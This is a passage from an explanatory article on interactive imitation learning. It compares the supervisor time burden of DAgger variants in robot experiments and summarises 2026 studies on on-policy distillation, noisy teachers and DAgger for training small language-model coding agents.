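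Suppose an intervention's k labels are worth m independent queries. The supervisor's burden per independent query is then (2L + k)/m. With L = 10 and k = 10, this ranges from 3, if every label adds something new, to 30, if the last nine add nothing. It falls below 20 if the ten labels are worth more than 1.5 independent ones. That seems achievable when a supervisor guides a ring over a peg, but less so when a fast robot barely moves between actions.

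Answering saved queries in one sitting would also mean fewer switches per answer. A supervisor could label 50 camera images with only two switches. But they would be labelling without controlling the robot, which the students in the study by Laskey and colleagues did poorly.

The ring-and-peg experiment by Hoque and colleagues is a more direct comparison, because it gave behaviour cloning extra demonstrations. If a human action takes two seconds, a switch at the middle estimate of 2.4 seconds takes as long as 1.2 actions.

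| Method | Human actions | Switches | Burden at L = 1.2 | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra demonstrations | 1,317 | hardly any | about 1,320 | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 1,540 | 668 | about 2,340 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 996 | 164 | about 1,190 | 48 |

LazyDAgger's corrections took slightly less of the person's time than the extra demonstrations and produced a policy that succeeded twice as often. SafeDAgger's corrections took almost twice as much time as the demonstrations, and its policy succeeded no more often. Asking for help can therefore be worth more than recording demonstrations, but a poor gate can remove the advantage. Above L = 2, or four seconds per switch, LazyDAgger would also have taken more time than the demonstrations. Each result comes from one training run, and the burden excludes the time spent resetting the scene.

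Having to watch the robot also increases the supervisor's effort per label. In the cable-routing experiment, each HG-DAgger label took about five steps of the supervisor's attention. Each ThriftyDAgger label took the equivalent of 1.4 actions, using the middle estimate for switching and assuming the supervisor could do something else between requests.

### When the robot can't copy its supervisor

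The theorems so far assume that the robot's network can reproduce the supervisor's behaviour perfectly. Recent research on language models has tested what happens when it can't. In this setting, fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers corresponds to behaviour cloning, and on-policy distillation corresponds to interactive imitation learning. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own answers, and the teacher scores them by how likely it would have been to generate them itself.

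To create teachers that their students could certainly imitate, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, first trained a copy of each student with reinforcement learning. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, fine-tuning was enough to match these teachers, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Fine-tuning fell well short when the answers came from a source the student could not imitate, such as a far more capable model.

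They explain this with a one-step problem, where errors can't accumulate. A strong teacher may rarely use the simple method that a weak student could learn, so its answers contain few examples of it. In interactive training, the student can try the simple method and learn from the teacher's score. A person who takes over a robot demonstrates their own method instead of scoring the robot's, so this benefit may not carry over to interventions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) likewise finds that interaction lets a smaller network succeed when the expert also indicates how good the available actions are.

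Interaction can also have an advantage when the supervisor makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert who chooses a random wrong action with probability η at each step. To perform as well as the expert would without these mistakes, the student needs a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). With η = 0.05 and T = 100 steps, this factor is 187, because only six in a thousand demonstrations contain no mistakes. If the student can query the expert in states the student reaches, the number of episodes needed grows at most with the square of T.

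In tests on adding long lists of numbers and on school mathematics problems, the interactive method did much better than fine-tuning when the teacher was noisy and about as well when it was not. People who operate robots also make mistakes, but they can discard a spoiled demonstration, which the model doesn't account for. They may also make more mistakes when they have to take over in the middle of a task.

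Sriraman and colleagues note that on-policy distillation often outperforms fine-tuning even when the teacher and student have the same architecture. Zhang, Gai and colleagues did not find this advantage in their experiments. Noisy teachers might explain the difference, but *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the theory of on-policy distillation as still relatively limited.

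### Supervisors that lose almost no time in switching

A program acting as the supervisor has no other work to interrupt and no hands to move into position. If L is close to zero, the burden per label is about 1 however long the intervention is, and random switching does not harm the supervisor's labels.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train small language models, the students, to fix software bugs. These models search files, edit code and run commands over many turns. A larger model, the teacher, supplied the correct action at every turn, whichever model was in control. In one version, the system chose at random before each turn whether the teacher or the student would act, and it gradually reduced the teacher's share. In another, the student started the task, then the teacher took over and finished it. The table shows the percentage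 of 466 test problems that each student solved after training.

| Training method | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger, one handover to the teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, random choice at every turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

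For either student alone, a difference of three or four points could be chance, but the methods rank in the same order for both. Early in training, the teacher's turns helped by keeping attempts on track. With about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20 per cent of a subset of 100 problems under random switching and 13 per cent under on-policy distillation, where the student acts alone from the start.

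The method with the most switching therefore did best, but this result is a poor guide to human supervision for two reasons. If the teacher acts half the time, a 50-turn attempt contains about 25 switches, which would exhaust a person. The teacher also labelled every turn in both versions, whereas a person who takes over labels only the actions they perform.

Interaction doesn't always help, even when switching control takes no time or effort. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign arriving patients to doctors, with an optimisation program as the expert. DAgger brought clear gains mainly when the expert knew which patients would arrive later and the policy didn't. When the expert had to plan without that knowledge, a single round of demonstrations was enough. The main burden was computing time,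 which the team roughly halved by accepting expert solutions within 2 per cent of the optimum, with little loss in quality.
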